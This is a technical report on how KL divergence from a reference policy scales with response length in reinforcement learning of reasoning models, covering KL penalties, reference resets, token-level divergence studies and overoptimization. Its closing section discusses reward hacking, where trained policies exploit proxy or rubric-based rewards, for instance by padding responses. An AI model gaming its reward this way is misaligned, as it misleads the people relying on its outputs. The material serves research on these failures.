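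- the average response length and the length limit, preferably with the spread of lengths
- the estimator, the number of responses and the standard error
- the prompts, the sampling temperature and any truncation
- which tokens count, especially end tokens and tool outputs

If space is short, the sequence KL and the average length are the most useful pair to report, because dividing the first by the second gives the pooled token KL. A sufficient caption might read: "Sequence KL from the initial checkpoint, trained policy first: 52 nats (standard error 1.3), k1, 64 responses to held-out AIME questions, temperature 1, no truncation, end tokens included, mean length 9,800 tokens, limit 32,000."

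## How KL penalties and reference resets interact with output length

The choice between summing and averaging KL also affects training. Many reinforcement learning runs subtract a KL penalty from the reward to keep the policy close to its reference. A summed penalty can discourage long outputs, while an averaged one can put almost no pressure on length. Some runs also replace the reference policy during training, after which the logged KL no longer measures the distance from the original model.

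### Penalties in the reward

The usual objective is to maximize

average reward − β · KL(p‖q),

where the coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that developers have most often used to train on human preferences, puts the penalty in the reward. The software subtracts β times the log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities at every token and adds the response's score at the last one. PPO maximizes the total, so on average a response loses β times the sequence KL.

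*Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026), a study of question answering across languages, points out that summing the penalty over tokens makes its effective strength β times length. The table shows this for β = 0.001 and an average KL of 0.01 nats per token.

| Response length | KL (nats) | Summed penalty | Averaged penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.00001 |
| 500 | 5 | 0.005 | 0.00001 |
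| 5,000 | 50 | 0.05 | 0.00001 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 0.2 | 0.00001 |

If a correct answer earns 1, a 20,000-token response has a higher expected reward after the KL penalty than a 500-token one only if it raises the chance of passing by more than 19.5 percentage points. At β = 0.01, the penalty on the long response would be 2 points, so even a guaranteed pass wouldn't make up for it.

Length alone still adds little to the penalty. Extra tokens add nothing where the policy and its reference agree, and going from 500 tokens to 5,000 at a constant stopping rate adds 6.7 nats, which would lower the reward by only 0.0067 at β = 0.001. A summed penalty mostly discourages long text in which the policy differs slightly from its reference at almost every token.

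*DeepSeek-R1* makes the same argument in an appendix comparing PPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that trained R1-Zero. Because PPO penalizes cumulative KL, it "may implicitly penalize the length of the response" and stop responses from growing. The paper argues this rather than showing it experimentally. The accompanying experiment compares the two algorithms' performance on competition mathematics, where PPO came close to GRPO after the team tuned one of PPO's other settings.

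The large training runs are only indirect evidence. Responses grew longer in Hu and colleagues' run, which had no KL penalty, and in R1-Zero's, which had a penalty of β = 0.001 in the loss. We can't tell from these two runs how much a summed penalty would have limited that growth.

Normalizing rewards within each group of responses, as GRPO does, can also make a KL penalty in the reward much stronger than you would expect from β. Suppose all 16 responses to a question pass. Their rewards would be identical without the penalty, and the question would have no effect on the update. The penalty makthe rewards differ by KL alone, and dividing by their standard deviation rescales those differences to a standard deviation of 1, whatever the value of β. The update then favours the responses with the lowest total KL, which will often be the shorter ones.

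### Penalties in the loss

GRPO adds a KL estimate to the loss instead of changing the reward. Implementations commonly average this estimate over tokens. *Distill Where the Student Goes* does so to keep the penalty's strength from depending on output length, as in the last column of the table. Its reward includes a separate length penalty to discourage runaway outputs.

The formula printed in *DeepSeek-R1* applies k3, the KL estimate that is never negative, to the probability of a whole output, without averaging over tokens. Taken literally, this would hardly restrain long responses. The derivative of k3 is (1 − r) times the derivative of the response's log-probability, where r is the reference policy's probability divided by the trained policy's. If typical responses are 200 nats more likely under the trained policy, r is about e⁻²⁰⁰, so the factor (1 − r) is practically 1 for almost every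 sample and the derivatives average out to zero. The software presumably computes the penalty token by token.

A KL penalty in the loss doesn't have to be averaged. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) adds a sum of token KLs to the loss. A description such as "KL in the loss, β = 0.001" is therefore incomplete without the formula for combining the token KLs.

### The limit that a penalty sets

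With a summed penalty, the objective itself limits the sequence KL. The reference policy has a KL of zero from itself, so it scores its own average reward. The best policy must score at least as much:

(average reward of p) − β · KL(p‖q) ≥ (average reward of q).

Rearranging gives

KL(p‖q) ≤ (gain in average reward) / β.

If the reward is between 0 and 1, a policy can gain at most 1 over the reference, so at β = 0.001 its KL divergence from the reference is at most 1,000 nats. This limit applies to any policy that does at least as well as the reference on the penalized objective, even if it is not optimal. R1-Zero's reward added a formatting score to the accuracy score, with equal weight. If each score ranges from 0 to 1, the total can reach 2, so the limit at the same β is 2,000 nats.

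This limit is the same at every output length, but the typical-response ceiling rises with length. At 0.207 nats per token, the ceiling passes 1,000 nats at about 4,800 tokens. For shorter responses, even a complete collapse onto one ordinary response would stay within the limit.

The optimal policy's KL from the reference model is usually far below 1,000 nats. This policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(reward/β) and rescales. With a pass-or-fail reward and β = 0.001, passing responses gain a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰ over failing ones, so the optimal policy passes practically every time. If the reference model passes 10% of the time, this takes only 2.3 nats. The reward gain is then 0.9, which puts the KL limit at 0.9/β = 900 nats. A network could move about 898 nats further from the reference model through changes that don't raise its reward, although each would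 slightly lower its score after the KL penalty.

With a larger coefficient, the KL penalty for reliably solving a hard question can exceed the reward. At β = 0.1, the KL limit is 10 nats. If the reference policy solves a question once in a million attempts, always solving it requires 13.8 nats, and the optimal policy solves it only about 2% of the time.

If the objective subtracts β times the average KL per token, the same reasoning limits the response-averaged token KL to the gain divided by β, or 1,000 nats per token at β = 0.001. This limit rules nothing out, because the absolute ceiling calculated earlier was only 23 nats per token. Limiting the average to at most 0.1 nats per token would require a β of 10, and would still allow 2,000 nats over 20,000 tokens.

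GRPO's updates fit neither calculation exactly. *A Comedy of Estimators* gives a form of the algorithm that also divides the reward term by the length of each response. If the software averages the penalty in the same way, both terms shrink together, and for responses of equal length the penalty is as strong relative to the reward as a summed one would be. Averaging alone therefore doesn't make GRPO's penalty thousands of times weaker.

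GRPO also divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group, which is 0.5 when half the responses pass and 0.24 when 15 of 16 do. This strengthens the reward term relative to the KL penalty, so a KL coefficient of 0.001 in the loss has the same effect as 0.0005 or 0.00024 would with undivided rewards.

### What the gradient leaves out

A token may affect sequence KL directly, because the trained and reference policies assign it different probabilities, and indirectly, by leading to text where their probabilities differ more or less. The indirect effect matters most for length, because whether the model stops or continues determines whether there are any later tokens.

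Suppose the trained policy and the reference each choose between a short method and a long one with equal probability. The short method adds no KL, but the long one leads to text that adds 10 nats, so the sequence KL is 5 nats. If the trained policy chose the long method only 40% of the time, the sequence KL would fall to 4.02 nats, with 0.02 from the choice itself and 4 from the later text. The gradient of sequence KL therefore pushes the policy away from the long method. A penalty that counts only the difference between the policies at each token wouldn't, because both give the two methods the same probabilities. It would only pull the later text closer to the reference.

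Zhang and Ba give the general formulas, in which ρₜ is the log-ratio at position t. The gradient of sequence KL multiplies the derivative of each token's log-probability by the sum of ρ from that token to the end of the response. The token-level gradient multiplies the same derivative by ρₜ alone. A KL estimate in the loss gives at best the token-level gradient, since ordinary differentiation treats the sampled text as fixed. The usual GRPO penalty therefore gives a policy no incentive to stop early to avoid the KL that later tokens would add. Summing the penalty over tokens wouldn't change this.

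Ignoring later tokens also removes an incentive to write longer responses. An averaged penalty would, in principle, favour padding, because adding 5,000 tokens on which the policies agree to a 5,000-token response halves its mean token KL. An update that ignores the effect of continuing doesn't reinforce this padding. *Distill Where the Student Goes* deliberately omits that part of the gradient because it is noisy.

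Differentiating a KL estimate can give the wrong gradient even for a single token. Tang and Munos show that k1, the plain log-ratio, adds only noise when used in the loss, because its derivative averages to zero. For a single token, the derivative of k3 averages to the gradient of KL(q‖p) rather than KL(p‖q). Over a whole response, it doesn't average to the gradient of the sequence KL in either order, because the samples come from p.

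The choice of KL gradient matters more when the policy is far from the reference. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on competition mathematics with a correct-answer reward. At β = 0.001, k3 in the loss and a correct KL gradient gave similar rewards at a given sequence KL. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model, where the KL was much larger. In that experiment, k3 in the loss barely reduced sequence KL. A correct token-level gradient reduced it, and the full sequence gradient reduced it faster. They suspect that long reinforcement learning runs would also show a difference, but didn't test any.

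*A Comedy of Estimators* compared four arrangements by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics:

| Estimate | Where it enters | Correct sequence gradient? | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | reward | yes | stable |
| k1 | loss | no | unstable |
| k3 | reward | no | collapsed |
| k3 | loss | no | stable |

In these experiments, the arrangement with the correct gradient also produced better models, both on tasks like those in training and on others.

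For reasoning models, Zhang and Ba instead recommend using token KLs in the loss. They found that sequence KL didn't help when outputs were long and rewards reliable. With their full method, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 53.9% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, compared with 50.8% with GRPO. The method also changed the estimator and the reference policy, so this gain doesn't show that token-level gradients are better.

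These results may be compatible. Zhang and Ba designed their estimator to have a correct token-level gradient, which none of the loss penalties in the table has. The full sequence gradient also gets noisier with length, since it multiplies each derivative by a sum of thousands of log-ratios. A developer needs the sequence gradient to get the gain-over-β limit, but may prefer a penalty that ignores later tokens if the goal is for the policy to explore long solutions. Nobody seems to have compared the two on output length with all else equal.

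### When changing only the answer is cheapest

A KL penalty can also affect which part of the response the policy changes. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies majority-vote rewards, which need no answer key. The software samples several responses to a question and rewards those that gave the most common final answer. Ye and colleagues argue that a KL penalty summed over tokens then favours changing the answer over changing the reasoning, because a different answer adds to the penalty at far fewer tokens than different reasoning does.

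For example, suppose the reference policy gives the popular answer 10% of the time after almost any reasoning. Always giving that answer adds 2.3 nats to the KL divergence, which lowers the reward by about 0.01 at their coefficient of 0.005. A difference of 0.01 nats at each of 3,000 reasoning tokens adds 30 nats and lowers the reward by 0.15.

The proof informally compares how much KL each change adds, and it doesn't hold in every case. Suppose one method always leads to the popular answer, and the reference policy picks that method 10% of the time. After any other method, the reference policy gives that answer once in a million attempts. Changing only the answer adds 13.8 nats in 90% of responses, or 12.4 on average. Always picking the right method adds 2.3 nats, all at the token where the policy chooses the method. Changing the answer therefore adds the least KL only if the reasoning leaves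 the answer fairly open, or if better reasoning requires changes at many tokens.

In Ye and colleagues' experiments, models trained on majority votes and similar self-generated rewards often improved at first and then got much worse. As they got worse, the number of different answers in a batch fell until the models gave the same answer to different questions. This fits the argument but doesn't show that the penalty caused the collapse, since majority voting rewards agreement with or without a KL term. Training no longer collapsed after they excluded the answer tokens from both the reward update and the penalty and replaced the all-or-nothing vote with a graded one.

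If answers are short, a policy can become useless in this way with only a few nats of KL per question. That would be hard to notice in a run where small wording differences add up to hundreds of nats.

### Replacing the reference policy

During R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps, DeepSeek replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that a policy can move far from its initial reference over thousands of steps, and that updating the reference balances exploration against stability. The team used the same schedule in R1's first reinforcement learning stage.

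*Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA's report on prolonged training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, describes resetting the reference when validation scores dropped sharply or stopped improving. Each reset also cleared the optimizer's running averages of past gradients. The resets were meant to keep the KL term from dominating the loss and shrinking the updates. The coefficient was 0.0001, so the penalty would have been tiny beside a reward of 1 unless the KL was very large. But the penalty's gradient can still matter once the reward provides little learning signal.

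Other developers have removed the KL penalty from reasoning runs, arguing that the policy has to diverge anyway. *Scaling Up RL* argues that this suits runs that start from a base model. NVIDIA's model had already learned to reason from R1's outputs, and the team found that a small penalty kept training stable and slowed the loss of entropy. After one reference reset, coding scores recovered from a sharp decline. The team also reset the optimizer, and sometimes changed the data or settings at the same point, so the new reference may not explain the whole recovery.

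Zhang and Ba move the reference gradually. After each update, the reference's weights become η times their old values plus 1 − η times the policy's. If the gradients change slowly and the penalty is weak, the reference settles about 1/(1 − η) steps behind the policy, or 100 steps for η = 0.99. KL from this reference measures how far the policy has moved recently, so it can stay level for an entire run while the policy keeps moving away from the original model.

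Resets also weaken any pressure against length. If a policy's responses have grown from 500 tokens to 5,000 by the time of a reset, the new reference writes 5,000-token responses too. Even a summed penalty then no longer favours the original length and only discourages further divergence from the new reference. The typical-response ceiling also rises, because the new reference's ordinary responses are longer.

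With a summed penalty, the KL in each stretch between resets still can't exceed the reward gained in that stretch divided by β. The gains add up to the total improvement, so for a reward between 0 and 1 and β = 0.001, the KLs of all the stretches can't sum to more than 1,000 nats. The KL from the original model isn't limited this way and can be much larger than that sum.

### KL from the original model

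When the reference is reset, the logged KL drops to zero although the policy hasn't changed. Adding up the KL from each stage doesn't generally give the total KL between the final policy and the original. For any given response, the log-ratio between those two policies is the sum of the log-ratios from each stage. But the total KL averages that sum over the final policy's responses, while the KL logged for each stage averages over responses from that stage's policy.

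Eight stages of 10 nats each total 80 nats if KL adds across stages. If the square root of KL adds instead, as Gao and colleagues assumed for iterated training, the total is (8 · √10)², or 640 nats.

When the reference is reset after each stage, the final policy's KL from the original can equal, exceed or fall below the sum of the stages' KLs. Suppose there are eight stages of 10 nats each. If each stage conditions the policy on passing a new test, which the previous policy passes with probability e⁻¹⁰, the final policy is the original conditioned on passing all eight tests. The original passes them all with probability e⁻⁸⁰, so the total KL is 80 nats. If each stage instead shifts the mean of some normally distributed feature of the responses by the same amount in the same direction, KL grows with the square of the total shift. Eight shifts then have 64 times the KL of one, or 640 nats.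 If later stages undo what earlier ones did, the total could be close to zero.

Total KL can also exceed the square-root rule's estimate, for example when length grows. Suppose a policy has a constant chance of stopping at each token, and training doubles its mean length five times, resetting the reference after each doubling. Each doubled policy has a KL of 0.31 nats from its reference, so the five stages sum to 1.5 nats. Adding the square roots and squaring the result gives 7.7 nats. But the final policy's mean length is 32 times the original's, and its KL from the original is 31 − log 32, or 27.5 nats.

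To measure the total KL divergence from the original model, researchers need to keep that model and compute its probabilities for responses sampled from the final policy. This takes one pass over each response and doesn't require the intermediate reference models.

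## Whether the KL of long runs reflects more optimization or more tokens

Published measurements don't show how much of the KL divergence in long reasoning runs comes from more optimization and how much from more tokens. The closest comparison, between two models trained from the same base model, suggests that both contribute. Arithmetic can split a rise in KL between length and KL per token, but neither part measures optimization.

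### Splitting a rise in KL

Sequence KL equals the average response length multiplied by the pooled token KL, which this section calls the rate. If the average length goes from L₀ to L₁ and the rate from r₀ to r₁, sequence KL changes by

(r₀ + r₁)/2 · (L₁ − L₀) + (L₀ + L₁)/2 · (r₁ − r₀).

The first term is the contribution of length and the second is the contribution of the rate.

Suppose a policy averages 500 tokens at a KL of 0.01 nats per token early in training, and 5,000 tokens at 0.004 nats per token later. Its total KL rises from 5 to 20 nats. At the average rate of 0.007, the added length contributes 0.007 × 4,500 = +31.5 nats. At the average length of 2,750, the lower rate contributes 2,750 × (−0.006) = −16.5 nats.

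Using the averages is a convention, because the split between length and rate depends on which we change first. If we change the length first, length contributes 45 nats and the rate −30. If we change the rate first, length contributes 18 nats and the rate −3. The formula above takes the mean of these two answers. Ratios don't depend on the order. Length went up by a factor of 10 and the rate fell to 0.4 of its old value, so KL went up by a factor of 4.

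Neither version works well when measuring from the start of training, because the policy is then identical to its reference and the rate is zero. The ratios are undefined, and the formula can never assign more than half of the rise to length, however much longer the responses have become. It is better to compare two checkpoints from later in the run.

Two different changes could produce the numbers in this example. In one, the original 500 tokens keep their 5 nats and the 4,500 new tokens add 15. The rate contribution is negative even though KL has not fallen at any token. In the other, the policy matches its reference exactly on the 4,500 new tokens, while the KL of the original 500 rises from 5 nats to 20. The formula gives +31.5 and −16.5 in both cases, so it does not distinguish additional KL on the new tokens from additional KL on the original ones.

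The length contribution can include a lot of optimization. If checking an answer makes it more likely to be right, training will favour longer responses that include a check. But the extra length can also be repetition. A higher rate is just as ambiguous, since it could come from better decisions or from changes in wording that don't affect reward. The length contribution also differs from the KL a policy needs to write longer responses, which was only 6.7 nats in the earlier example with a constant chance of stopping.

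Sequence KL is the sum, over positions, of the probability that a response reaches the position multiplied by the average token KL there. The KL that longer responses add therefore depends on the token KL at late positions, not on the average for the whole response. If token KL averages 0.01 nats over the first 500 tokens and 0.001 after that, going from 500 tokens to 5,000 adds 4.5 nats, whereas extrapolating from the first 500 tokens would predict an increase of 45.

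### Where reinforcement learning changes a model

Token-level comparisons of models before and after training give some idea of the rate. In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a trained model and its base model over responses written by the trained model, and compared their next-token distributions at every position. These are the right positions to look at because sequence KL also averages over the trained policy's own text.

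Their main comparison uses two models trained from Qwen2.5-32B. One is from Zeng and colleagues' SimpleRL project, which used GRPO. The other was trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the KL penalty and lets a single update raise a token's probability further. On AIME 2024, with 32 responses per question, the trained and base distributions had near-zero divergence at more than 83% of positions for the DAPO model and more than 98% for the SimpleRL model. The pattern also held for smaller Qwen models and for Mistral-Small-24B.

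*RAST* (2025) reports a similar result using a different measure. Given the text that a 32-billion-parameter model wrote after reinforcement learning, the base model recovered 95.22% of the tokens. But a small share of a long response can still be a large number of tokens. In a 20,000-token response, 4.78% is 956 tokens and 17% is 3,400.

Reinforcement learning seems to change fewer tokens than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base both ways on the same mathematics questions. The reinforcement learning model had a much smaller KL from the base model but scored slightly higher on AIME 2024 (55.7%, versus 52.0% for the better of two fine-tuned models). The words whose ranking changed most under reinforcement learning included "But" and "So",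 which often mark a turn in the reasoning.

Meng and colleagues also found that average divergence was highest near the beginning of a response, lower through the middle, and slightly higher again at the end. They connect the first peak with choosing an approach, and the second with formatting the answer and stopping. If longer responses are longer mostly in the middle, their extra tokens should add less KL than the average token does. But individual responses varied a lot, with large divergences scattered throughout. The plots also give position as a fraction of the response's length, so they can't show whether divergence is lower at the ten-thousandth token than at the thousandth.

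One experiment holds length fixed. It uses checkpoints from a DAPO run on a 7-billion-parameter model and evaluates them all on the same responses, written by the final checkpoint. Divergence from the base model rose throughout training, fastest at the positions where it was already largest. Longer responses can't explain this rise, so the policy was moving further from the base model at particular tokens. The earlier checkpoints would have written different text, though, so these measurements don't give the sequence KL at any point before the end.

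### Jensen–Shannon divergence and KL

Meng and colleagues measured Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence rather than the KL in this report's formulas. JS divergence is the average of the KLs from each of the two distributions to their equal mixture. It is the same in either order and never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. It therefore stays finite even when a sampler has removed tokens from one of the distributions, which is one reason they chose it.

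| Change in the probability of one token | KL (nats) | JS divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% to 60% | 0.081 | 0.020 |
| 50% to 90% | 0.368 | 0.102 |
| 1% to 100% | 4.6 | 0.67 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 100% | 13.8 | 0.69 |

(In the first two rows, a single other token has the rest of the probability.)

For small changes, JS divergence is about a quarter of the KL. A JS divergence of 0.001 would look like zero on most plots, but it corresponds to a token KL of about 0.004 nats. If 83% of the tokens in a 20,000-token response had that KL, they would add 66 nats to the sequence KL. The sequence KL can therefore be large even when JS divergence is near zero at most positions.

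For large changes the problem is the reverse, because JS divergence barely distinguishes a change that adds 4.6 nats of KL from one that adds 13.8. Such changes are uncommon but do occur. In the DAPO model, at positions with a JS divergence above 0.1, about 5% of the trained model's most likely tokens had a probability below 1% under the base model. A policy that nearly always chose such a token would add more than 4 nats of KL each time. The SimpleRL model had almost no such tokens.

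The main analysis also used truncated distributions, with top-p set to 0.7. Suppose the base model gives one token a probability of 75% and training raises it to 95%. After truncation, both models choose that token every time, so the JS divergence is zero, while the KL between the full distributions is 0.14 nats. Meng and colleagues repeated the analysis with estimates of the full distributions and again found that most positions had changed very little. Truncation is therefore an unlikely explanation for the sparsity, but the repeated analysis still doesn't give a KL value.

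The share of positions that changed also isn't enough to infer the total KL. Training the 7-billion-parameter model with a tighter limit on how far an update could raise a token's probability changed fewer positions, but the largest changes were larger.

### Swapping tokens between the two models

To find out which changes matter for accuracy, Meng and colleagues let the base model write a response but sampled the next token from the trained model wherever the JS divergence exceeded a threshold. After a set number of these interventions, the base model finished the response alone. They then looked for the number of interventions needed to match the trained model's accuracy.

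The table gives Meng and colleagues' results for AIME 2024, counting only swaps that changed the token. The lengths are approximate because they come from dividing the number of swaps by the swaps' share of the tokens, which Meng and colleagues calculated separately for each response.

| Trained model | Swaps needed | Share of tokens | Implied length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | 38 | 3.86% | about 980 | 8% to over 25% |
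| DAPO | 280 | 7.8% | about 3,600 | 8% to over 44% |

The stronger model's gains took 7.4 times as many swaps. Its responses were about 3.6 times as long, and the share of swapped tokens was twice as high. By the formula for KL, length accounts for about 152 of the 242 additional swaps and the higher share for about 90. On AIME 2025, the number of swaps went from 13 to 230, and length and share each increased about fourfold.

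This is the best available evidence that a stronger model changes more decisions per token as well as writing more tokens. If DAPO had only produced longer responses, with the same density of important changes, the share would have stayed at about 4%. However, the two models were trained on different data with different algorithms, which confounds the comparison. The thresholds also differed, at 0.03 for SimpleRL on AIME 2024 and 0.08 for DAPO. Fewer positions qualify at a higher threshold, so a common threshold might well have shown a larger difference in share.

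A count of swaps doesn't measure KL, since one swap could add a tenth of a nat and another ten nats. It also leaves out every change below the threshold. A token whose probability rises from 40% to 60% has a JS divergence of 0.02, too small to trigger a swap in any of the Qwen experiments, but a thousand such changes would add 81 nats.

Meng and colleagues prove a related bound. If the threshold applied to token KL, the sequence KL from the swapped policy to the trained one would be at most the threshold times the average number of positions not swapped. At 0.03 nats and 1,000 positions, the bound is 30 nats. The swapped policy can therefore match the trained model's accuracy while still being far from it in KL. On AIME 2025 it scored over 14%, slightly better than the SimpleRL model's 12.7%, so some of the remaining differences may not have been helping.

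The experiment also works in reverse. When the trained model wrote the response and the base model supplied tokens at the high-divergence positions, changing 29 tokens was enough to lower SimpleRL's accuracy on AIME 2024 to about the base model's, and changing 173 was enough for DAPO. Most of the substituted tokens were plausible in context. A few dozen such tokens can evidently decide whether a solution succeeds, so it is hard to judge how important a change is from its KL.

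### Runs that record both KL and length

Few reports seem to plot KL and response length together. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* plots both, and length follows several patterns across its successive stages.

In the second stage, after the first reset of the reference policy, validation scores kept improving while response length stayed about the same. Any KL from the new reference that built up then must have come mainly from higher KL per token. The third stage added instruction-following data and ended with a sudden jump in length, mostly because the model repeated its answers and failed to produce the end-of-sequence token. The team then penalized responses that did not end properly, and length fell modestly. In the sixth and seventh stages, which used 32 samples per question instead of 16, length rose again and validation scores improved with it.

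Failure to stop is the clearest case of extra tokens without better reasoning, but even there the accounting could mislead. Suppose a response has 2,000 tokens and 20 nats of KL, and the policy then repeats its answer ten times, in 300 tokens each time. If the reference policy would have stopped with probability 0.99 before each repetition, each decision to continue adds 4.6 nats, and the repeated text adds perhaps almost nothing. KL rises from 20 nats to 66, and the rate rises from 0.01 nats per token to about 0.013. The formula would assign 11 of the 46 additional nats to the higher rate, although the reasoning has not improved.

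The stages can't serve as controlled comparisons, because the team changed data, rewards and sampling between them.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, also plot response length and KL. They trained base models to answer factual questions accurately and in detail, rewarding them for including facts the base model already knew and for avoiding false claims. For Qwen2.5-14B, the average response grew from about 100 tokens to about 700, while KL from the base model rose slowly from zero and settled at around 0.005.

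The figure of 0.005 nats is almost certainly an average per token, because it is too small to be a sequence KL from the base model. By the reward bound given earlier, a sequence KL of 0.005 nats would let the average of a reward between 0 and 1 change by at most 0.05. The reward for including known facts rose from about 0.4 to about 0.75, which requires a sequence KL of at least 0.245 nats. If the average is pooled over all tokens, the sequence KL at 700 tokens would be about 3.5 nats.

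A total of 3.5 nats is small, and ordinary changes in format and length could account for much of it. A badly formatted response scores −1 and a correctly formatted one 0, and the average started at about −0.6, so only about 40% of responses had the right format. Getting nearly all of them right takes about 0.9 nats. Making responses seven times as long would take 4.1 nats if the base model had a constant chance of stopping at each token, which is more than the estimated total. Presumably the base model's lengths varied more than this assumption implies, or the rounded figures are slightly off. The two changes also overlap, since a response that stops too early will lack the required answer section.

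The training settings list the KL loss as switched off, so a penalty did not keep the KL low. Li and colleagues attribute the growth in length mainly to the reward for including more facts. The answers grew longer, while the reasoning before them got shorter. A policy that covers more of a checklist has to write more, so many of the extra tokens in this run resulted from optimization. We can learn less from this run about long reasoning, where the reward usually depends only on a short final answer.

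### An older comparison at matched lengths

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) asked whether length is a proxy for KL. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO on dialogue and summaries, with and without a penalty for longer responses, and varied how strongly training kept the model close to its starting point. The preferred responses in their data averaged only 80 tokens for dialogue and 38 for summaries.

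KL and length were only weakly correlated across these models. Some models trained with the length penalty and a weak pull towards the starting point wrote responses as short as those of models with a strong pull and no length penalty, but had significantly higher KL. GPT-4 also preferred the weak-pull models' responses more often. Length can't explain this difference in KL, because the responses were equally long.

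Park and colleagues also tracked two dialogue models during training, one with the length penalty and one without. Without the penalty, responses became almost twice as long within the first tenth of an epoch. The model's win rate peaked at that point, while its KL and response length kept rising. With the penalty, length rose little at first and the win rate improved steadily. The penalized model finished with a higher win rate, roughly half the length and less than 40% of the KL. Its KL per token must therefore have been below about 80% of the other model's, so shorter responses account for most of the difference in KL, but not all.

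The higher win rate is fairly convincing because GPT-4, which judged the responses, tends to favour longer ones. The first model's later increase in KL came with longer responses but no detectable improvement in GPT-4's judgments. These 2024 results come from short responses and a method that learns from fixed pairs, so they show that KL and length can behave this way, but not that they usually do in reasoning runs.

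### Tests that would separate the explanations

Researchers who keep a run's checkpoints could answer much of the question without further training. One test is to measure every checkpoint's KL per token on the same partial responses. Suppose sequence KL rises from 40 to 80 nats while average length grows from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. If KL per token on the shared text stays at 0.01 nats, longer responses explain the rise. If it doubles to 0.02, the first 4,000 tokens would account for all 80 nats, and the new tokens must be adding very little. The shared text should come from both early and late checkpoints, because a policy may have changed most on the kind of text it now writes.

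Responses of equal length are hard to compare across checkpoints, because an 8,000-token response might be a failed attempt for an early checkpoint and a normal solution for a later one. Its log-ratio also includes the change in the probability of writing 8,000 tokens at all, which researchers would have to subtract before comparing content. It would be cleaner to train two models that differ only in their length limit and record the KL of each. If KL doubled along with length while the reward barely rose, most of the increase in KL would have little to do with the reward. Tang and colleagues compared two length limits but did not include KL.

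Another test is to sample many responses to each question from the trained and original models and calculate the KL between their distributions of final answers. This answer KL can't exceed the sequence KL. If it levels off at 2 nats while the sequence KL goes from 50 to 200, the policy is changing how it reaches its answers, but the answers themselves are hardly changing. The estimate is unreliable for answers that the original model almost never gives.

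An improvement in accuracy requires a minimum sequence KL, which is log(1/p) for a policy that always passes a question the base model passes with probability p. For the two models in the swapping experiments, the average accuracies on AIME 2024 imply minimums of at least 0.13 nats for SimpleRL and 0.48 nats for DAPO. A difference of 100 nats between their sequence KLs would therefore be far more than the difference in accuracy requires.

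A real network may be unable to get close to that minimum, but the swapping experiments provide a benchmark that two real networks can reach together. The swapped policy differs from the base model only where the trained model supplies the token, so its sequence KL from the base model is the sum of the token KLs at those positions, averaged over its responses. On AIME 2024, the trained model supplied 75 tokens per response for SimpleRL and 410 for DAPO, including tokens that matched the base model's choice. If the KL at each position were 0.37 nats, as it is for a shift from 50% to 90%, the totals would be 28 and 151 nats. The real totals could be quite different, and measuring them would require sampling without top-p truncation. If the DAPO total were 151 nats and the DAPO model's own sequence KL were 600, about three-quarters of the model's KL would have been unnecessary for its accuracy.

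## What a rising ceiling means for predicting overoptimization

Longer outputs raise the KL ceiling, but they worsen overoptimization only if training also ends at a higher KL and the policy uses the added KL to exploit errors in the proxy reward. Some evidence supports the first condition, but the second is mostly an assumption. It is more certain that Gao and colleagues' curve can mislead anyone who reads it at a KL summed over thousands of extra tokens.

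### The case for expecting worse overoptimization

The argument has four steps:

1. Longer outputs raise the KL ceiling.
2. Training moves the policy further towards the ceiling, so long-output runs end at a higher KL.
3. The policy spends the added KL on raising the proxy reward.
4. Gold reward therefore falls further than in short-output runs.

Only the claim about the ceiling has been proved. The typical-response ceiling limits KL to a narrow range for short answers but allows thousands of nats in long chains of thought. It doesn't determine where training stops, since best-of-n sampling keeps KL below log n at any length.

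There are few measurements of how much of this room a training run uses. In Park and colleagues' dialogue runs, the model with responses about twice as long also had more than twice the KL. A KL penalty summed over tokens would limit KL at any length, but many developers of reasoning models drop the penalty, average it instead, or keep replacing the reference policy. Long-output runs therefore probably end at a higher KL, but nobody has measured how fast KL grows with length.

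The assumption that the added KL goes towards raising the proxy reward is doubtful when a program checks only a short final answer, because changes in wording then add KL without changing the score. The assumption is more plausible when a judge or reward model scores the whole response, because every extra paragraph can affect the score. Gao and colleagues give the example of a proxy whose training data always favoured longer answers. Such a proxy would keep rewarding length after it stopped helping. In other experiments, they had seen policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

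Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) give some evidence of this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with a language model scoring each response against a rubric (a list of weighted criteria). Even when they trained with a strong judge, evaluators who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while evaluators without it preferred the original. The trained model's responses were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Criteria that rewarded a response for including something were correlated with longer responses and lower overall quality, but may not have caused either.

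Even if the policy uses its KL to increase proxy reward, gold reward needn't fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and noise are both normally distributed, expected gold reward always rises with proxy reward. If the two have equal variance, expected gold reward rises half as fast as proxy reward. Gold reward falls only if the proxy has a different kind of error, such as becoming unreliable on unusual responses. The best defense of the worrying argument is probably that very long responses may well be unusual for a proxy trained on short ones.

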